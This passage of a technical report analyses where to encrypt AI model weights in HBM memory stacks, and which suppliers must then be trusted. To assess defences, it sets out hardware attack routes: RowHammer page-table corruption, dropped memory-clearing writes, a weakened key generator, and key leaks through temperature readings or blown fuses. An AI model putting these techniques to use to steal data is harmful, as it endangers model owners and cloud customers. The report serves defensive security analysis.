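In this respect, a GPU is more like the CPU than like GuardNN, because it runs whatever programs its users write. Gu and colleagues list program code, its arguments, launch settings and command queues, along with weights and other user data, as things that Nvidia's confidential mode must protect. In GPUBreach, an attack reported in April 2026 on The Hacker News' *hardware security* page, an ordinary program used RowHammer to corrupt a GPU's page tables in GDDR6 memory and could then read and write any part of that memory. Tags would detect flipped bits like these, but not an old page-table entry that was once valid.

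A simpler attack exploits the erasing of memory between customers. Nvidia's confidential mode clears GPU memory before someone else uses it. An attacker on the link could drop the writes that clear it, rent the GPU next and read what the previous customer left behind. If the GPU still used the same data key, it would decrypt the old weights for the attacker. This would be theft through stale data, but the GPU can prevent it by using a new key for each customer, without any help from the base die.

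A new key is not enough to protect page tables on a shared GPU. Suppose the GPU reassigns a page of memory from one program to another that holds the weights. If an attacker drops the write that removes the first program's access, that program can keep reading the page. Separate keys for the two programs would help only if the GPU chose the key based on which program made the request, not which page it requested.

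But with 2 MB pages and 8-byte entries, the page tables for all 432 GB on an MI455X would take up less than 2 MB. A GPU could keep them on its own die or protect them with a small integrity tree. The weights need only their one shared counter. *MGX* (2020) extends this to other data that an accelerator writes in a regular pattern. The chip derives each counter value from its own record of the computation, so it doesn't need to store the counters in memory.

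A company that only wants to keep its weights from being stolen can therefore get the freshness it needs from the GPU. A guard in the base die is easier to justify for data that changes irregularly, such as the key-value cache of a busy service. If an attacker drops the write that should replace one user's entries with another's, the model will compute its next reply partly from the wrong conversation, and some of the first user's text could appear in the second user's answer.

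## When the memory controller and computation move into the base die

On today's GPUs the memory controller sits on the GPU die, so encrypting in the controller means encrypting in the GPU. Custom HBM can move the controller into the base die, as Nvidia's NVHBM, announced on 26 August 2026, does. If a designer copied the server approach and put an AES engine in that controller, the weights would cross the interposer link, which has the easiest wires to tap, as plaintext. The engine would provide only storage encryption, because it would encrypt the weights after they reached the stack.

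### What moves and what then crosses the link

Yogananda and Li divide the controller into five parts: a front end that receives requests and maps their addresses, queues that hold the requests, a scheduler that chooses DRAM commands, a maintenance engine for refresh and RowHammer protection, and error-correction logic. They simulate four ways of splitting these parts between the dies.

| Placement | Left on the GPU die | Moved to the base die | What crosses the link |
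|---|---|---|---|
| Host controller | Everything | Nothing | All DRAM commands, and data |
| Base-die maintenance | Everything but maintenance | Refresh and RowHammer protection | Read, write and row commands, and data |
| Base-die scheduling | Front end, address mapping, error correction | Scheduler, data buffers, maintenance | Packets of requests and data |
| Base-die controller | A thin link adapter | The complete controller | Packets of requests and data |

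Moving only the maintenance engine makes no difference to encryption, because the data still passes through a controller on the GPU die. This change also adds the least area and power to the base die, at 0.24 mm² and 0.12 watts.

The larger moves appeal to GPU designers because they get rid of HBM4's wide interface. In the simulation, a narrow die-to-die link took up 61% less of the GPU's edge and, together with the relocated controller, freed 16.85 mm² of GPU area per stack, or about 135 mm² for eight stacks. Nearly 90% of the saving came from the interface rather than the controller's logic.

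The likely standard for such links is UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), which defines how dies from different designers connect inside a package. *UCIe Use Cases for Memory Applications in AI and HPC Systems* (Tarde, 2026) describes a custom HBM stack that has its controller in the base die and uses UCIe to exchange packets with the processor. *cHBM for AI* (Rajendiran, 2025) reports that executives from Amazon, Marvell, Samsung, SK hynix and Synopsys worried on a panel that too much customisation would split the market, as it had with earlier memories. A shared link standard would limit such a split.

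A narrower link also changes how hard it is to tap. Yogananda and Li's version has 1,024 data wires, half for each direction, so an attacker would need 512 contacts instead of 2,048 to record everything the GPU reads from one stack. But each wire runs at 32 Gb/s, four times HBM4's standard rate, and a probe disturbs a faster signal more easily. It is hard to tell which effect would matter more.

Addresses are hard to hide on HBM4 because its commands have fixed timing and dummy writes share wires with reads. A packet link removes both obstacles. With the controller in the base die, as with the Hybrid Memory Cube, the GPU sends an address in a packet and waits for the reply, and each direction has its own wires. The base die could discard a dummy write before it reached the DRAM. InvisiMem and ObfusMem would therefore suit this kind of custom HBM much better than they suit HBM4.

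### NVHBM and Samsung's roadmap

Nvidia says NVHBM offers up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E, uses 15% less power and frees up to 25% more area on the compute die. In a technical post, Nvidia also says the new interface and its supporting circuits take up to 67% less area. According to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), outsiders can check only the 67% figure, because it follows from the pin count. Nvidia has not disclosed the baseline for its other comparisons, and HBM4E was not yet shipping in volume.

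Before Nvidia announced its product, Marvell (2024) announced a custom design with a faster serial link and some memory support logic on the base die, and claimed up to 70% lower interface power. Nvidia has a named partner, Amazon's chip designer Annapurna Labs, but nobody has said which Amazon chip will use NVHBM, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (2026). Nvidia plans to use the same technology in its own future GPUs but has not said when. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*, reports that the Feynman generation will have custom HBM, which could be NVHBM or something else.

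Nvidia does not mention encryption in either the announcement or the technical post. NVHBM could still be a good place for link encryption, since Nvidia designs both the link protocol and the controller and would not need JEDEC's agreement to add it. Memory makers would build the base die to Nvidia's design, so the customer would have to trust more than one company with any keys the die held.

Samsung set out a longer plan at Hot Chips 2026, a chip-design conference. According to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company would begin by replacing the wide interface and moving the controller into the base die. It would then add sensors, self-test circuits, connections to external memory, and processing elements, which are small processors that take over part of the accelerator's work. The last step is zHBM, which stacks the DRAM directly on top of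 the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

zHBM would have no interposer link to encrypt. If the processor also took over the base die's functions, the memory controller would be back on the processor die, and an encryption engine there would protect everything stacked above it. The choice between encrypting in the GPU and in a separate base die could therefore apply to only a few generations of HBM.

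### Where GPU-side encryption has to go

When the memory controller moves into the base die, a GPU-side encryption engine has to sit between the GPU's caches and its link adapter, so that the adapter handles only ciphertext. AES-XTS works as before, because the engine still has access to the address the GPU requested. It does not need the bank and row to which the base die maps that address.

If the error-correction logic stays on the GPU, it can correct the ciphertext before the engine decrypts it. If the logic moves to the base die, a bit could still flip on the link after correction, so the link needs its own error check. UCIe's adapters can provide one and retransmit damaged packets.

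Once error correction moves into the base die, the GPU also loses direct control of the spare bits where Intel stores its authentication tags. A custom packet format could compensate by reserving space for a tag, and it could also include space for SecDDR's write checksum.

The longer route to memory adds delay. Yogananda and Li found that a link with a one-way delay of 10 nanoseconds added 20.1 to 22.8 nanoseconds to a read on an idle system, with almost no loss of bandwidth. At 40 nanoseconds each way, long sequential reads fell to between 84% and 93% of normal speed, because each channel could keep only 128 requests in progress. Link encryption with pads prepared in advance should add little delay, but a slow cipher in the path of every packet would require more storage for requests in progress.

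Some proposed designs also let data reach HBM without passing through the GPU. *Beyond Capacity* (2026) proposes DASH, which adds stacks of high-bandwidth flash to the package and connects their base dies directly to those of the HBM. A company could store a whole model in flash and copy parts of it to HBM as needed. Plaintext could also leak from these direct links, so link encryption would have to cover them too.

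GPU-side encryption would cover them automatically, but the usual form of AES-XTS ties each block's ciphertext to a memory address, so a block copied from flash to a different HBM address would decrypt to random-looking data. The GPU would have to encrypt each block according to its position in the model instead. It would also need a key that survives a restart, because flash keeps its contents when the power is off.

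### What the base die can do with ciphertext

Much of the base die's work depends only on where the data is. Refreshing a row, counting how often the GPU activates it, and sending RowHammer protection commands are the same for ciphertext as for plaintext. Samsung's proposed repair scheme, which redirects requests for failed cells to spare memory on the base die, also works the same way for both. Temperature sensors and voltage monitors don't use the data.

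Error correction reads the data but doesn't need to know what the bits mean, so a code computed from ciphertext corrects ciphertext just as well. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq et al., 2025) proposes making the DRAM dies cheaper by removing their built-in error correction and leaving all of it to the memory controller. The paper's Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors, and its checksums, which detect them, would both work on encrypted weights.

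They also want to adjust the strength of the protection to suit the data, which could conflict with encryption. An error in the exponent of a floating-point weight can change the weight's size enormously, while an error in its last digit hardly matters, so it makes sense to protect the exponent more strongly. Under AES-XTS, an error in any bit of the ciphertext corrupts the whole decrypted block, so every bit needs protection. Counter mode keeps each bit in its position, so the controller could still give the exponents more protection.

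Calculations on the weights themselves are a different matter. SK hynix's StreamDQ, described by Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *StreamDQ*, is a good example because it does something simple. Many services store weights as 4-bit integers to save space and convert them to 16-bit numbers before use. Each group of weights shares a scale s and an offset z, and the conversion is

weight = (x − z) × s

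If the stored integer x is 11, the zero point z is 8 and the scale s is 0.02, the weight is 0.02 × (11 − 8) = 0.06. StreamDQ does this calculation in the base die as the GPU reads. With GPU-side encryption, the base die would have only encrypted versions of x, z and s. It might receive 3 in place of 11 and multiply by a meaningless scale, and the GPU could not recover the weight from the result.

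Jeong and colleagues found that converting the weights took 40–80% of the response time of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and that StreamDQ let the system generate text up to 2.20 times as fast. If the weights were encrypted, the base die would need the data key to use StreamDQ, and the link would need separate encryption for the converted weights, which take up four times as many bytes as the originals. StreamDQ can leave some data unconverted, so a GPU could keep conversations under its own key and let the base die decrypt only the weights. That would suit a company mainly worried about losing its weights poorly, because the base die would still hold the key to them.

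This conversion could happen in the GPU instead of the base die. Today's GPUs do it slowly because they use their general-purpose cores, but Jeong and colleagues mention earlier proposals to build hardware for it into the GPU. A converter placed just after the GPU's decryption engine could deliver much of the speedup without exposing plaintext to the stack. Jeong and colleagues object that such proposals require intrusive changes to the GPU.

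Samsung's processing elements are harder to replace. They save power by doing part of the calculation next to the memory and sending only the result to the GPU. They lose this advantage if the weights have to go to the GPU first.

### Computing with only part of the secret

*Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani, Zhang and Sadredini, 2025) considers two ways to compute in untrusted memory without revealing the data. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations directly on ciphertext, but it is orders of magnitude too slow. Secret sharing is more practical. It splits each number into two shares, neither of which reveals anything about the number on its own.

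Suppose the GPU hides the weight 5 using arithmetic that wraps round at 16. It generates a secret pad of 9 and stores 12 in memory, since 12 + 9 = 21, which wraps round to 5. To multiply the weight by 3, the base die computes 12 × 3 = 36, which wraps round to 4, and the GPU computes 9 × 3 = 27, which wraps round to 11. Adding 4 and 11 gives 15, which equals 5 × 3, although the base die never had the weight.

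The same method works for a whole matrix of weights W, stored as C = W − P, where P is a matrix of pads:

W × v = (C × v) + (P × v)

The base die multiplies C by the input v, while the GPU regenerates the pad P from its key and multiplies that by v. This saves bandwidth because the GPU no longer reads the weights over the link, but the GPU does as many multiplications as before and still needs a pad for every weight.

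SecNDP, an earlier design, handled only linear operations such as this one, and the processor became a bottleneck when there was a lot of public data. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and colleagues use garbled circuits for the nonlinear steps and do some of the processor's work in advance. On UPMEM, a commercial DDR4 memory with small processors inside, their system ran one neural network 14.66 times as fast as a protected CPU, and the security measures added 4% to the running time. A GPU with HBM would be much harder to beat than a CPU.

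For language models, the GPU would also have to hide v, which makes the scheme more complicated. If the base die receives v in readable form, it gets the intermediate results of users' conversations. Because those results also depend on the weights, a malicious base die that collected the inputs to successive layers might be able to solve for the weights between them, even though it had only C.

### Guaranteeable Memory

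GPU-side encryption also conflicts with a proposal that puts trust in the memory instead of the GPU. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) suggests placing an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks to check what an AI accelerator is being used for. The chiplet would watch the memory traffic, take snapshots of the memory's contents, and repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations to check the results. It would then sign a statement about the workload that doesn't depend on trusting the accelerator die.

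This suits cases where the accelerator's owner is the suspect, such as a state that has agreed by treaty to limit its AI training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives several reasons for using the memory this way. All the leading accelerators depend on HBM, which is hard to make and has direct access to the weights. A checking circuit for HBM would also be easier to transfer between accelerators than one built into a particular GPU.

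If the GPU encrypts everything, the chiplet has only ciphertext. It could still count reads and writes and track their addresses, which might be enough to tell training from text generation, but it could not identify the model or repeat a calculation. An owner who wanted to hide a workload could therefore defeat most of the checks by turning on the GPU's encryption, which is meant to prevent theft.

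A compromise might work for audits after the fact. The chiplet could save and sign a snapshot of the ciphertext, and an inspector could later ask for the key. Finding a false key that decrypted gigabytes of saved ciphertext into a different, plausible model would be practically impossible. Continuous checks would still require giving the chiplet the key while the accelerator was running, and anyone who compromised the chiplet could then steal the weights.

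Link plus storage encryption would fit Petrie's proposal better, because the chiplet could check the data after removing one layer of encryption and before applying the other. The inspector's chip could then access the model, while the weights would stay hidden from someone tapping the package. Theft prevention and inspection can therefore coexist, but the design that best protects weights from the memory stack also prevents the stack from checking them.

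### How many encryption engines each placement needs

The placements also differ in how much hardware they need. As an example, take the roughly 22 TB/s that VentureBeat gives for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, spread evenly over eight stacks. Assume that each AES engine runs at 2 GHz and completes one 16-byte block per cycle. To encrypt or decrypt all the data once, the GPU needs

22 TB/s ÷ 16 bytes = 1.375 trillion blocks per second

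1.375 trillion ÷ 2 billion ≈ 688 engines, or 86 for each stack.

Link encryption needs that many on each side of the link. Storage encryption adds another set in the base dies.

| Placement | Engines on the GPU die | Engines in each base die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-side | 688 | 0 | 688 |
| Link only | 688 | 86 | 1,376 |
| Link plus storage | 688 | 172 | 2,064 |
| GPU-side plus link | 1,376 | 86 | 2,064 |

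The last two rows need the same number of engines, but GPU-side plus link encryption puts half as many of them under the DRAM.

These totals cover only the data, not authentication tags, spare engines, or the extra AES operations that AES-XTS uses for its tweaks. A packet link also carries addresses and headers, which doubled the link traffic in Yogananda and Li's simulation of long sequential reads. At that ratio, encrypting every packet in full would require about twice as many link engines as the table shows.

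### Heat and area in the base die

The base die probably has enough room for the encryption engines. With AES engines like those assumed in the SecDDR study, handling one stack's share of the example, 172 billion blocks a second, would take about 62 mm² in a 45-nanometre process. At 14 nanometres, using Yogananda and Li's scaling factor for logic, the engines would take about 13 mm² for link encryption and 26 mm² for link plus storage encryption. They would take less in a 4-nanometre base die. Yogananda and Li's complete relocated controller, with its link interface, adds 7.06 mm², and Samsung says most of a standard base die is passive wiring with space to spare.

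Heat is a tighter limit, because the base die lies under the DRAM. Above 85 °C the controller has to refresh the cells twice as often, and 95 °C is the operating limit. In Yogananda and Li's main example, the hottest DRAM die in a sixteen-die stack starts at 85 °C and reaches 89.5 °C with a relocated controller and a die-to-die link. Each further watt in the base die adds 2.33 °C, so only about 2.4 watts remain:

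(95 − 89.5) ÷ 2.33 ≈ 2.4 watts

Their stack runs at 2,048 GB/s, or 128 billion AES blocks a second. Link encryption could therefore use at most about 18 picojoules per block, or about 9 if the stack also encrypted stored data. At the 302 picojoules per block from the InvisiMem simulations, link encryption would heat this stack by about 90 °C.

If the link used 0.3 picojoules per bit instead of 0.6, the stack would run at 82.8 °C and leave about 5.2 watts for encryption, or 41 picojoules per block for one pass. Better cooling would also leave more power for encryption. Samsung says its proposed "heat path block" over the interface circuits lowers peak temperature by more than 35%, but the company also expects power density to rise from 0.5 to over 2.0 watts per square millimetre between HBM4E and HBM5.

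Other circuits will draw on the same few watts. Jeong and colleagues put the power of one StreamDQ conversion block at 0.355 watts. Blocks on all 64 of HBM4's pseudo-channels would together use 22.7 watts, which in Yogananda and Li's model would heat the DRAM by 53 °C. Since Jeong and colleagues consider StreamDQ practical, they must expect better cooling or assume that the blocks rarely all run at full power. Either way, a customer might not have enough cooling to run both StreamDQ and encryption in the base die.

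The GPU die can handle far more extra heat. At 18 picojoules per block, encrypting all 22 TB/s there would take about 25 watts, a little over 1% of the power of the 2,000-watt accelerators in Nvidia's example. At 302 picojoules it would take about 415 watts, which is a lot of extra heat, but the GPU die has better cooling.

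## Who makes the base die and what they would have to be trusted with

Even if a base die has enough room and cooling for an encryption engine, a customer would have to trust the companies that design and make the die. There are often several, though people tend to call them "the memory vendor", and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron organise the work differently. How much these companies could compromise the secrecy of a model's weights depends mostly on where the encryption happens.

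### Five jobs and who does them

The **base-die designer** creates the circuits, often using ready-made blocks from other companies. A **foundry**, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures the base die. The **DRAM maker** produces the memory dies. The **stack assembler and tester** joins the memory dies to the base die, tests the stack and repairs bad cells. The **package assembler** mounts the finished stacks beside the GPU die.

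All three memory makers produce their own DRAM and build their own stacks. TSMC often does the last job with a process called CoWoS, which SK hynix (2026) describes as placing logic chips and HBM side by side in one package. The three differ most in who manufactures the base die:

| Memory maker | Base die for HBM4 | Base die for HBM4E |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm class | TSMC, reportedly mostly 3 nm; Intel reportedly under consideration |
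| Samsung | Samsung, 4 nm | Samsung, 4 nm, or 2 nm for some custom versions; TSMC reportedly for some custom versions |
| Micron | Micron | TSMC |

SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) cites an estimate that TSMC's HBM4 base dies cost three to four times as much as SK hynix's own DRAM dies, which would explain an interest in Intel. SK hynix responded that "some of the reports are not true" but did not say which.

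Samsung has its own foundry (Samsung, 2026), so it can do the first four jobs itself. A customer then has fewer companies to check, but an agency that infiltrated Samsung could in principle reach the design, the factory and the tests that might catch a change. This arrangement may not last for custom HBM. *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Samsung as pairing its own foundry with TSMC.

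Micron's chief executive credited part of HBM4's performance to an "in-house advanced CMOS base die", according to Wccftech's *Micron Ships Industry’s Fastest 11 Gbps HBM4 Modules*. For HBM4E, Micron expects TSMC to make the base dies for both standard and custom versions, with production increasing in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026).

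### When the GPU company designs the base die

With NVHBM, Nvidia takes over the design of the base die. Counterpoint Research says the three memory makers will build it to a single Nvidia design, but nobody has named the makers or their foundries. Nvidia describes the base die as "designed and validated with leading memory vendors", so the makers' engineers probably know the design well. According to Korean press reports summarised by TrendForce (2025), Nvidia's reasons for designing base dies are bargaining power and cost. The reports don't mention security.

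Other customers also share the work on the base die. Samsung is reportedly developing custom HBM4E for Meta's AI chips, with Meta-specific functions in a 2 nm base die. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Reportedly Developing Custom HBM4E for Meta, Plans 2nm Base Die Production* says early custom base dies should include design blocks for memory controllers and die-to-die links. If those blocks come from outside suppliers, each supplier is another party to check. SK hynix has a design team in San Jose that works directly with large American customers on base dies, according to TrendForce.

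If Nvidia designed the base die and TSMC made it, Nvidia's GPU customers would not have to trust a new company with its design or manufacture, since they already trust both companies. The memory maker would still receive the finished dies, stack DRAM on them and test them.

### What a dishonest party could do

A company might be dishonest, or a state agency might have someone inside the company. The table compares GPU-side encryption with encryption in the base die alone, assuming the GPU designer is honest.

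| Role | GPU-side encryption | Encryption in the base die |
|---|---|---|
| Base-die designer | Record ciphertext and addresses; corrupt, replay or withhold data | Also read plaintext, copy keys and weaken the engine |
| Foundry | The same, if it understands the design well enough to change it | The same as the designer, with the same condition |
| DRAM maker | Record ciphertext and row addresses; corrupt, replay or withhold data | No more than that with storage encryption; plaintext with link encryption alone |
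| Stack assembler and tester | Leave test access open or swap a die, and so reach ciphertext | Reach plaintext or keys through the test circuits or a swapped base die |
| Package assembler | Tap the link or wire out test pins, and so reach ciphertext | Get plaintext from the link with storage encryption alone; otherwise depends on the test pins |

With GPU-side encryption, none of the five can read the weights from the memory stack. Replay can expose plaintext in a few cases, such as altered page tables, but the GPU can guard against those itself. The parties could still do a lot of damage. For example, a hidden timer in the base die could make every stack from one maker fail on the same day, and encryption in either place would not prevent it.

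Moving the encryption into the base die gives most of the new power over the data to the die's designer and foundry. The DRAM maker gains none if the base die encrypts stored data. But all three memory makers do more than make DRAM, so a customer can't rely on the memory maker gaining no power unless somebody else controls the base die and its tests.

Weakening the engine may be the best attack, because the engine can keep working perfectly. A 256-bit key should have 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Suppose the base die's random number generator secretly picks from only 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone who knew which ones could try a billion a second:

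2⁴⁰ ÷ 1,000,000,000 per second ≈ 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

The ciphertext would still look random to anyone testing the chip. If the link's session key depended on that generator, an attacker who had recorded the link's traffic could decrypt it without the base die having to send out anything secret.

### Getting data out of a chip with no network connection

A thief who can read plaintext inside a base die gains little until the data leaves the building. The base die has no network connection, but the data can get out in four other ways.

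The link to the GPU is the fastest route for a hidden circuit in the base die to leak data. On a rented GPU, the circuit could ignore the writes that should clear the memory between customers, just as an attacker on the link could drop them. An accomplice who rented the GPU next could read a prearranged sequence of addresses to get the previous customer's weights, then send them over the internet like any other data.

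Using a new GPU-side key for each customer also defeats this plan, but encryption in the base die would not, because the compromised die would have the key.

The plan is much harder to carry out in a data centre that runs only its owner's software. Under the draft SL5 standard, the most valuable models are kept in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues require these to run only authorised code, and they want hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, for example, 64 GB would take almost six days to leave.

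A limit like that does little to protect keys, because a 256-bit key would pass in about a quarter of a millisecond. The key could also be hidden in data that looks harmless. For example, HBM stacks report their temperature to the GPU. If an operator logged one reading a second, a base die built to leak keys could hide one bit in each reading by making the last digit odd or even, and the whole key would take a little over four minutes. An attacker would still need the ciphertext, which means tapping the link or reaching the memory by some other route.

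A person or program would have to read the data out through the **test ports**. Reading 64 GB through the slower port would take about 21 minutes at the speed in JEDEC's 2015 standard. The GPU controls that port, so a thief would need to subvert the GPU's firmware first. The direct-access port doesn't depend on the GPU, but someone would have to reach the outside of the package, find the right pins and connect equipment to them.

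A base die could also leak data through **emissions**, by varying its power use in a pattern that a nearby receiver can detect. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues require filtered power supplies and shielded racks that weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The DRAM dies on top of the base die should also help obscure any signal. Gu, Li and colleagues argue in *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* that stacking makes radiated signals harder to interpret and that upper layers partly hide the heat patterns of those below. A slow leak could still expose keys, but it is impractical for stealing weights because 64 GB would take about 16,000 years at one bit a second.

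**Failed parts** are the slowest route for leaking a key and the easiest to overlook. DRAM loses its contents without power, but chips can also contain fuses that store bits permanently. A hidden circuit could burn a key into 256 spare fuses and then fake a fault. The operator would return the GPU under warranty, and someone at the maker could read the fuses. The key would be useful only to someone with a recording from before the failure. An operator can block this route by destroying failed GPUs instead of returning them, but would lose the refund.

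### Stolen recipes and sabotaged chips

The Korean memory makers have a documented problem with employees who take secrets to competitors. In 2016, Samsung's process for making 18 nm DRAM leaked to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야* (유, 2026) reports that Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing the process and that the leak led to a prison sentence of six years and four months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports that a South Korean court found a 620-step recipe was taken under a plan called "Project Hefei".

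A former Samsung manager who was involved has since confirmed much of this. While appealing a heavy sentence in September 2026, the manager admitted wrongdoing for the first time and said that the process CXMT used was Samsung's, as 채 (2026) reports in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) describes similar testimony from an engineer who had spent almost three decades at Samsung.

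A former SK hynix employee was also convicted of leaking secrets, but they were about camera sensors, not memory. The employee leaked them to Chinese companies while looking for a job, including at Huawei's chip unit, and the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence, according to Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*.

These cases involved copying, not changing a product that went to customers. A thief can copy a recipe and leave, but a saboteur has to get a change into a chip past colleagues and tests, then keep it secret for as long as the chip is in use. The people in these cases sold what they knew or used it to find work, whereas sabotage would mainly interest an intelligence agency.

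The thefts still show that trusted, senior people at these companies have broken the rules for a competitor, so an agency with more to offer could probably recruit someone. Stolen documents could also help a saboteur. *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (Knechtel, 2021) points out that someone who doesn't fully understand a chip's layout can't easily insert a targeted malicious circuit. A stolen base-die design would provide that understanding, and a list of the vendor's private test commands might make a malicious circuit unnecessary. The recipe that went to CXMT was for DRAM cells and included neither the design nor the commands.

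Convictions for leaking technology are a poor basis for ranking suppliers. South Korea treats leading DRAM technology as a national asset and prosecutes people who leak it, so its courts produce a public record. A country that rarely brought such cases could have more theft, with less of it publicly reported.

### Finding a hidden circuit

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. It can be always on or triggered by a signal, and it can leak data, slow the chip down or stop it. None of the works discussed here reports one in a shipped HBM stack. As with probing, this lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety.

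Knechtel doubts that a foundry is the most likely place for malicious hardware to be added. Discovery would "fatally disrupt" the foundry's business, so Knechtel expects foundries to do everything they can to stop malicious employees. Knechtel considers bought-in design blocks, dishonest designers and hacked design tools more plausible entry points, and tampering with finished chips on their way to customers arguably more plausible still. Custom base dies will have more blocks from more sources, which makes the design stage the bigger worry.

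A foundry could be ruined if it were caught adding hidden circuits, which is a good reason to expect it to refuse ordinary criminals and competitors. That reason is weaker against a state, which may not care whether the foundry survives. Hidden circuits are also hard to discover, so a foundry may not fear being caught.

Functional tests are unlikely to find a circuit that waits for a secret signal. If the signal is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion different values per second would need 292 years on average to find it. A circuit that copies a key can also be very small, because it only has to store 256 bits and detect the signal. It should need less space than a single AES engine, on a base die whose main blocks cover about 89 mm².

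Physical inspection is more promising. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes how the company, which analyses other firms' chips, took a Micron HBM3E stack from an Nvidia server and examined its structure and materials. This shows that an outside laboratory can obtain and open these parts. However, TechInsights was studying how Micron built the stack, so finding nothing malicious would be weak evidence that nothing malicious was there.

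Inspection of this kind usually destroys the stack. Gu and Li's paper counts this as an advantage of 3D chips, because an attacker can't remove layers without breaking them, but an inspector has the same difficulty. The inspector can therefore check only a sample. If a foundry had altered the pattern it used for every die, one thorough examination could reveal it. If an agency had swapped the base die in only one stack in 1,000, an inspector who destroyed 100 stacks would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding even one:

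1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The inspector also needs the correct layout for comparison. With standard HBM, the memory maker owns the layout and would have to share it. A GPU company that designed its own base die would already have it. This is a security advantage of custom HBM, though no one is adopting it for that reason.

Another defence is to divide the work so that no factory has the full design. In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and another adds the upper layers of wiring. Knechtel mentions a 28 nm process that Samsung split between Austin and South Korea. Gu, Li and colleagues suggest dividing the design into whole dies, each made in a different factory. That would make it harder to place a Trojan precisely, but a base die with a working encryption engine still holds both the key and the plaintext. With GPU-side encryption, the base die never receives either.

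### Companies the customer already trusts

Someone who favours encryption in the base die can object that the customer already has to trust the GPU's designer and foundry. The weights are in plaintext on the GPU die, so if either company were dishonest, they would be exposed wherever the encryption was done. TSMC makes the GPU dies for both Nvidia and AMD. When it also makes the base die, the customer has to trust another chip but not another foundry.

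This argument is persuasive for a base die that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, but weaker for the other combinations of designer and foundry. Samsung's base dies come from a foundry that doesn't make those GPUs, and Intel would also be new to most customers. Whichever foundry makes the base die, the memory maker assembles and tests the stacks.

Trusting a company is also different from trusting every one of its factories. TSMC would make 12 nm base dies with different equipment and staff from those it uses for GPUs, so encrypting in the base die would mean trusting more people, even within the same company. An agency with an agent at only the older factory could attack an encryption engine in the base die but not one in the GPU.

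The objection does show that GPU-side encryption can't eliminate supply-chain risk. A customer who seriously distrusts TSMC has no good option among the designs discussed here. For everyone else, the extra risk of encrypting in the base die comes mainly from the memory maker and whoever helped design the die.

### Applying the SL5 draft's supplier rules

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues warns that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". Most of the draft's supplier rules refer to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The rules weren't written with base dies in mind, and some fit them better than others.

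| Rule in the draft | What it would mean for a base die |
|---|---|
| List all suppliers by importance | Identify the designer, foundry, tester and assembler of each stack, and the sources of its design blocks |
| Pass security terms down to subcontractors | Bind the memory maker and its foundry through the GPU maker's contracts |
| Screen outside developers | Check the people who design the base die, including those at the memory maker |
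| Test a sample of accelerators before accepting them | Confirm that security features work; would probably miss a dormant circuit |
| Inspect parts before use and periodically | Look for swapped or added dies with X-rays and electrical tests |
| Custom-develop parts whose risk is unacceptable | Have a trusted company design the base die |
| Use several suppliers where possible | Buy stacks from more than one memory maker |

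The length of the supply chain makes the rules on contracts and lists hard to comply with. The draft asks for checks that reach "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". If an AI company bought servers from an assembler, the assembler would be the third party, Nvidia the fourth, SK hynix the fifth and TSMC, which makes the base die, the sixth. The checks could then stop at SK hynix, one step before the factory that matters most. TSMC would be the fifth party only if the AI company bought its GPUs directly from Nvidia.

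Factory locations change as well. In early 2026, Micron opened an assembly and test site in Gujarat, India, that could eventually handle up to a tenth of its worldwide output, according to TrendForce. It isn't clear whether the site will work on HBM, but a customer following the draft would want to find out.

Customers may also lack the bargaining power to insist on any of this. One Micron executive has said the memory shortage could last well beyond 2028, which is about when AI companies are supposed to be ready for the draft's standard. A supplier that can sell everything it makes has little reason to let a customer vet its engineers or inspect its layouts. Nvidia has a better chance than an AI company because it is one of the largest buyers.

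The acceptance test is a weak defence for a different reason. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to confirm that memory isolation blocks the host, attestation gives valid proofs and the accelerator rejects unsigned code. A sabotaged base die could pass all three checks. X-rays could show a die added to the stack, but they would probably miss a few thousand extra transistors in a 4 nm chip.

The draft also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chip factories for sensitive work. Private companies need a government contract to use it, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest it only for "some components". It would help with base dies only if an approved factory could make them at the scale and performance that HBM needs.

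GPU-side encryption makes most of these rules less urgent for secrecy. An AI company would still want stacks that work and don't corrupt its models, but it wouldn't have to vet a memory maker's designers to keep its weights secret from them.

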